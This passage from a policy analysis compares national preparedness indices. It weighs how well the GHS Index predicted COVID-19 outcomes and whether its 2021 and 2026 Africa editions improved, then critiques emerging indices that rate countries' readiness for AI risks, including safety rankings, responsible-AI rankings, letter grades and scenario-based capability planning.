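Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, argue that critics applied the wrong test. They object partly to the method, because death counts aren't comparable, no single number captures success in a pandemic, and a snapshot of many countries can't show what effect a policy had. Their more important argument is that these indices are meant to find gaps in capacities that are "necessary, but not sufficient" for a good response. Leadership and trust also decide the outcome, they argue, but countries can't hold one another to account for lacking them. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, had drawn the opposite conclusion and called for a fundamental reassessment of how to measure preparedness.

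Stoto and colleagues are right that a country can be well equipped and badly led. But if a capacity is necessary, as they claim, countries without it should rarely do well. The data that Abbey and colleagues collected allow a rough check of this. The table shows the four OECD countries with the highest detection scores in 2019 and the four with the lowest.

| Country | Detection score, 2019 | Tests per 1,000 people, May 2020 | COVID-19 deaths per million, May 2020 |
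|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98.2 | 32 | 260 |
| Australia | 97.3 | 39 | 4 |
| Latvia | 97.3 | 45 | 10 |
| Canada | 96.4 | 33 | 145 |
| Luxembourg | 41.7 | 96 | 165 |
| Colombia | 41.7 | 4 | 10 |
| Iceland | 37.2 | 166 | 29 |
| New Zealand | 36.7 | 46 | 4 |

Three of the four low scorers had tested more per head than any of the high scorers. Countries count tests in different ways, so New Zealand's narrow lead over Latvia means little, but Iceland had done five times as much testing per head as the United States. Either these countries had capacities that the index missed, or they built them within weeks. Either way, a low score did not show that a country lacked something necessary. Bad leadership can explain why a country with good laboratories tested too little, but not why a country with a low score tested so much.

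An index meant to guide improvement also needs some predictive power. A health minister who spends money to close a gap is betting that closing it will help, and the index's makers need some evidence that it does. That evidence could come from how well a country performs the task that the indicator describes, and doesn't have to come from deaths in a pandemic.

The 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues, which Stoto co-authored, comes close to such a test because surveillance systems are meant to find infections. After adjusting for income, a 10% higher score on the whole index was associated with a 15% higher share of infections reported. This supports the index, although the estimates of true infections again come from IHME. But a 10% higher score for detection was associated with only a 4% higher share, and the indicator for real-time surveillance and reporting showed no association. A 10%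 higher score for the risk environment was associated with a 27% higher share.

Researchers can also control for fixed features such as geography by looking at changes within countries. Headley, Kim and Tozan (2025), in *Countries' progress towards Global Health Security (GHS) increased health systems resilience*, did this for 191 countries and concluded that progress on health security made health systems more resilient during the pandemic. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* found that, across 96 countries, higher JEE scores were associated with lower death rates from other infectious diseases but had limited value for predicting COVID-19 outcomes. This suggests that such tools may measure readiness for familiar diseases better than readiness for a new one, though wealth could explain some of the pattern.

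The risk environment is the part of the index that best matches COVID-19 outcomes, but it is also the part a health ministry can do least about. The evidence is much weaker for the parts a ministry can act on, such as laboratories, plans and exercises, which makes it harder to use the ranking to guide policy.

### The 2021 edition and the Africa index of 2026

The second edition of the GHS Index, published in 2021, expanded from 140 questions to 171 and replaced the expert panel's weights with neutral ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Methodology* (2026) explains that the 2019 weights gave too little weight to health systems and the risk environment, both of which proved "tremendously important" in the pandemic.

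The move to neutral weights, which gave each of the six categories one-sixth of the score, was a smaller change than it appears. The health system category's weight stayed at 16.7%, while the risk environment's rose from 12.8% to 16.7%, with most of the increase taken from detection and response. The United States stayed in first place, but its score fell from 83.5 to 75.9. Neutral weights alone would have lowered it by only about half a point, so nearly all of the fall must have come from changes in the questions and their answers.

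The revision doesn't seem to have made the index a better guide to the pandemic. Ledesma and colleagues used the 2021 scores in their main analysis. Those scores were not strictly a prediction, because the index's team had revised the framework during the pandemic, but the researchers got nearly identical results with the 2019 scores.

The next edition, the Africa Health Security Index, covers only Africa. It came out on 22 July 2026, during an Ebola outbreak in Central Africa. The Gates Foundation funded the work, and NTI, Brown University's Pandemic Center, the Economist Group's research business and the Science for Africa Foundation led it. The index scores 54 countries on 190 questions, including new ones about climate and the supply of vaccines and medicines. A group of African experts helped revise the questions, and universities in Tunisia and South Africa helped check the answers.

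The average score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5, according to GHS Index's *Tracking Progress and Building Resilience* (2026). Scores rose by 20 points for detection and reporting, 13.2 for the health system and 11.4 for rapid response, all categories that had been weaker predictors of COVID-19 deaths. The only score to fall was for risk environment, the strongest predictor, which dropped by 1.7. The researchers finished in January 2026, so the scores may not show the full effect of recent cuts in American and European aid.

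Backscoring makes the comparison with 2021 possible, but for four questions that changed after work had begun, the researchers assumed that a country without a capacity in 2026 had never had it. This hides any capacity a country lost and so exaggerates progress, though four questions out of 190 can't account for much of a nine-point rise. Governments publishing more information could account for more of it, because the index still counts only public evidence and a government can gain points by putting an existing plan online.

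The new index is more useful as a list of gaps than as a ranking, because a finance minister can use the list without knowing the country's rank. For example, African countries average 56.5 for their ability to develop vaccines, treatments and tests but only 20.7 for their ability to deliver them. According to Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa's Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026), 85% have an agency that can approve new products, but only 22% have public plans for handling a surge of supplies.

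The makers are also more careful about what the scores mean, though not consistently. The methodology says that the framework should be viewed "not as a predictive measure", since political decisions, the type of disease and chance all shape the outcome, and the report says that the index does not rank countries. But the report also says that most countries with high scores had lower mortality in the pandemic, without adding there that this depends on which estimates of deaths are used. The launch statement calls Africa "nearly 30% more prepared" than five years ago because its score rose from 32.4 to 41.5. Zero on this scale does not mean no capacity, so a percentage rise in the score does not show an equal rise in preparedness.

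## Assessments of countries' readiness for AI risks, 2025 and 2026

Most international AI rankings measure how well placed a country is to use AI, and few measure how well it can prevent, detect and respond to harm from AI. According to *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers what countries need to adopt AI, such as digital infrastructure and skilled workers. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, covers how ready governments are to use AI in the public sector. An economy that runs on digital services is well placed to adopt AI but also has more to lose in a cyberattack, so the same fact can raise a country's score on adoption and lower it on safety.

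The established rankings disagree about which countries are ready for AI. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Are We Ready for AI?* (2026) compared seven leading indexes and found average correlations of only 33 to 47%, which means that scores on one index account for roughly a tenth to a fifth of the variation in another. The indexes measure different things, but several of them use the word "readiness" or something close to it, which can mislead readers. The bank's researchers warn that countries may "invest for the index" instead of building real capability. They propose a scorecard adapted to each country's circumstances, which would probably be more useful to planners but make it harder to compare countries fairly.

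### Scoring countries on AI safety

The closest AI equivalent of the GHS Index is the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from a group led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It scores 40 countries on six pillars, using a 100-point scale.

| Pillar | What the researchers counted | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity, reported AI incidents | Incidents worldwide rose from 366 in 2022 to 7,979 by October 2024 |
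| National institutions | AI safety institutes and similar bodies | Nine of the 40 countries had one |
| Governance instruments | Laws and technical or policy frameworks | 17 countries had at least one |
| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety | China and the United States produced 57% of the papers |
| International participation | Signatures and attendance at ten events | The United States took part in all ten, Canada and the United Kingdom in nine each |
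| Existential safety | Government plans (60%) and company plans (40%) for AI that could threaten humanity's survival | No government had a plan |

The United States came first with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). Scores dropped from 40.2 for the Netherlands, in 12th place, to 27.9 for Argentina, in 13th. Less than seven points separated 13th place from 32nd, so ranks in that range mean very little.

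Argentina's position also shows how a yes-or-no question about institutions can mislead. The country took part in none of the ten international events. Its rank probably comes from its Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security, which Zeng's group counted as a national AI safety institution based on a government notice about new tools against cybercrime. The unit uses AI to fight crime, which is very different from testing whether AI models are dangerous.

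Every government scored zero on the existential safety pillar, so a country could gain points only from its companies. Zeng's group took the company grades from the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. The institute had graded six companies in three countries, so no other country could score above zero. Google DeepMind's D counted towards the United Kingdom's score, although the company's owner is American.

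The Global Index on Responsible AI, published by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, is based on human rights and ranks countries in a very different order. It covers 135 countries and bases 60% of each score on AI policy, 10% on the work of civil society groups and 30% on general conditions such as the rule of law. It then deducts points from governments that use AI for purposes such as social scoring.

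| Country | Rank on AI safety, 2025 (of 40) | Rank on responsible AI, 2026 (of 135) | Range of ranks on responsible AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 27 | 21–33 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 7 | 6–11 |
| China | 3 | 42 | 40–72 |
| South Korea | 4 | 37 | 37–44 |
| Italy | 14 | 2 | 2–3 |
| Norway | 28 | 1 | 1 |

Norway ranks above the United States on one index and 27 places below it on the other. The indices cover different sets of countries, but that can't explain the change in order. The two groups of researchers define readiness differently, so the rankings together show little about whether Norway is ready for AI risks.

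The last column improves on a bare ranking by giving a range of ranks for each country. Adeleke and colleagues recalculated the ranks in 15 ways, combining five methods of putting the data on a common scale with three sets of weights. For each country, they dropped the highest and lowest ranks and published the range that remained. Norway came first every time. South Africa ranked 77th, but reasonable alternatives put it anywhere from 48th to 79th. Across the linear methods, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

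Even these ranges are too narrow. They leave out geometric averaging, which penalises countries with a very weak area, because it changed the ranks more than any other choice. Yet readers would most want to see that variant if safety depends on the weakest link, as Sam Nunn argued for nuclear materials. The ranges also reflect only the choice of formula, not the chance that a researcher missed or misread a law.

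### Grades without a total

In November 2026, Zeng's group took a different approach in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng led the project jointly with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries and used the answers to grade each country on 22 indicators, from S (the best) through A, B and C to D. They declined to combine the grades into overall scores or to rank the countries.

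Like NTI, they gave credit only for public evidence. But on many indicators they also required proof that a government had used its rules, which matters because governments adopt rules much more often than they act on them. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a country had an active policy, and only 45% in the Global South.

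The indicator on incident reporting shows how the grading works. The table applies its six questions to three invented countries.

| Question | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an official channel for reporting AI incidents? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do formal rules require anyone to report them? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does reporting cover near misses? | No | Yes | Yes |
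| Are there formal arrangements for sharing the information? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have officials published a record of a specific incident since 2024? | No | No | Yes |
| Have officials responded to an incident listed in a public database? | No | No | No |
| Grade | B | B | S |

An A requires a channel, a duty to report and a published record of a real incident. An S also requires sharing arrangements and a yes to either the near-miss question or the last question. A country with any one of the channel, the duty or the sharing arrangements gets a B. Only six of the 24 countries reached S or A.

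The strength of this method is that a government can't make up for a missing legal duty with a good website, as it could under NTI's weighted sums. Its weakness is that the grades are spaced very unevenly. Country 1 has almost nothing and Country 2 has a nearly complete system, but both get a B. If Country 2 then publishes a single record, it jumps two grades to S. That record is some evidence that the system works, but publishing it is also an easy way to "invest for the index", and a country that has had no serious incidents may have nothing to publish.

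On the indicators for institutions, 51% of grades were S or A, compared with 27% for accountability, which includes who is legally responsible for an AI system's actions. The World Internet Conference presents this as a gap in governance. The gap is probably real, but some of the difference arises because the criteria for accountability are stricter. Sixteen countries reached the top two grades for standard-setting, where a country can earn an A with national AI standards, membership of the international standards committee and a published work plan. An A for legal responsibility requires laws that set duties for at least four of five groups (developers, providers, deployers, users and regulators) and proof that officials have acted on them.

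The report does not rank countries, but it charts their grades, so a journalist could create a ranking by counting each country's S and A grades. The listed contributors include Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent, and several indicators give a country credit for what its companies publish. Fixed rules for each grade reduce the room for favouritism, but the choice of rules still leaves some.

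Broad grades are also uncertain near their boundaries, so they need margins of error just as ranks do. Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, scored 30 countries and the European Union on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems could feel pleasure or suffering. Language models produced draft scores, which people reviewed over several rounds. The Netherlands' score ranged from 30.4 to 50.3 between rounds, and Rost concluded that readers should rely more on his five tiers, each about 20 points wide, than on exact ranks. But that range crosses the boundary between two tiers at 40. The American range, 38.5 to 50.3, also crosses it, although Rost writes that the United States stayed in one tier throughout.

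### Profiles and scenarios

Other researchers have dropped the overall grade and kept the list of strengths and weaknesses. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, argue that the danger from an AI model depends partly on the society that receives it, while developers mostly test the model alone. Their framework sorts indicators into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make harm more likely, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services.
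- Coping capacity covers what a country can use in the immediate aftermath of a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicines.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

They tried it on Australia, for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. For biological risks they used the GHS Index, because it publishes its detailed answers as well as its totals. They found no equally useful index for cybersecurity. The trial suggested that Australia should improve its medical stockpiles, screening of purchases of dangerous materials, and government cybersecurity practices.

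Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no total score. They couldn't say whether its results were good enough, because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience and they had no other countries to compare. Many of their sources were themselves rankings, which hide this problem because they show only that a country is ahead of others. Australia came fourth in the world on the GHS Index in 2019, for example, but it could have done so even if no country was ready.

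*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) bases its standard on emergency scenarios in four areas: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system, and the use of AI to concentrate power. It defines a capability as an action on a target, such as containing a model already in use. For each scenario, raters decide whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They then rate how well it would work and what harm it might cause to others.

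A government using the method chooses a rule, such as favouring capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing serious harm, and counts the scenarios in which each capability meets it. The method produces no composite score. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. Under a rule that counted only decisive measures, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models qualified in 32%.

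The pilot also gives a reason to distrust average scores. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated, and none of the 12 had a substitute. A country with 11 of them would score 92 out of 100 on an equally weighted index but would still fail in those scenarios. These results are only illustrative, because the team rated just 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. Mengesha and colleagues identify what governments need but don't check which governments have it, so a country would have to audit its own capabilities before using the method to assess its readiness.

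### What the AI assessments owe to the nuclear and health indices

Of these assessments, only the framework by Gandhi and colleagues clearly draws on the GHS Index, which it uses as a data source. The others resemble the NTI and GHS indices but have different stated origins. The *Global Index for AI Safety* grew out of the AGILE Index, a broader assessment of AI governance by Zeng's group. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* that the project started with 14 countries in 2024 and now covers 40. Adeleke and colleagues started from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, Rost from a handbook on composite indices by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, and Mengesha and colleagues from defence and emergency planning.

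No prominent proposal seems to name the NTI Index or the GHS Index as its model for ranking countries on AI. The similarities between AI indices and these two more likely come from standard practice in building composite indices. As a result, the makers of AI indices have had little reason to address the GHS Index's failure to predict COVID-19 outcomes. After that failure, *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2020) argued that a few simple rules of thumb might serve governments better in a crisis than a global index.

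### Where the model fits AI badly

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, operate in only a few countries. A question about supervising them is therefore vital in the United States but barely applies to Peru. NTI handled a similar division by ranking countries with weapons-usable nuclear material separately from those without it. The designer of an AI index could do the same, assessing whether the few host countries can inspect a developer and stop a release, and whether the rest can detect and withstand harm from models built elsewhere.

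Another option is to grade the companies, as the Future of Life Institute does. In its 2024 grades for existential safety strategy, Anthropic did best with a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and OpenAI a D−, while Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI failed. The grades are aimed at the people who decide how to train and release models, and a company can respond to them faster than a parliament can. But they don't show whether hospitals could keep working through a cyberattack or whether a regulator could force a reckless company to stop. Mengesha and colleagues also point out that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed the danger thresholds its developer set. Governments should be the ones to check. Zeng's group added company and country results together, but publishing them side by side would make more sense, because the sum hides which of the two is failing.

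Harm from AI also crosses borders, so a country's own laws may be a poor measure of how safe its people are. A model released in one country can help criminals in another within hours. National scores also count shared rules repeatedly. In his foreword to the report by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar, a foundation president, attributes roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since 2024 to the EU's AI Act alone. An index could give more weight to links between countries. The World Internet Conference's indicator for these links covers joint warnings, agreements to share information and multinational exercises. Only seven of its 24 countries reached the top two grades. A stricter version would record how long a warning took to reach each country during an exercise.

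Questions about AI go out of date much faster than questions about fences or laboratories. In February 2025 Zeng's group gave the United States credit for its AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. By November 2026 the group had added an indicator on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The evidence also goes out of date. The 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI used policies and initiatives from no later than September 2025.

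When its questions change, NTI backscores earlier editions, but that works poorly when the thing in question did not exist in the earlier year. The designer of an AI index could keep a stable core of questions about functions, such as whether anyone has the power to take a dangerous system offline, and replace the questions about particular technologies every year. Adeleke and colleagues have a useful rule for comparing editions, which is to compare only matching facts, such as whether a policy exists and whether it is binding, and not total scores.

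Counts of AI incidents may be the least reliable evidence, because they depend on how much gets reported. The *Global Index for AI Safety* takes its counts from an OECD monitor that relies on news coverage, and it gives countries with more recorded incidents lower scores. This penalises countries with a free and attentive press, much as early COVID-19 comparisons penalised countries that tested widely. The nearly 22-fold rise in recorded incidents between 2022 and 2024 must partly reflect growing media interest in AI after the release of ChatGPT.

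The World Internet Conference's grading creates the opposite incentive, since a government gains by publishing an incident it has handled. An index designer could go further by borrowing a method from the better COVID-19 studies, which estimated what share of infections each country had detected. Researchers could sample AI incidents from independent sources, such as court records and security companies, and check what share the national authority already knew about. A high share would be good evidence that the reporting system works, regardless of how many incidents the country had.
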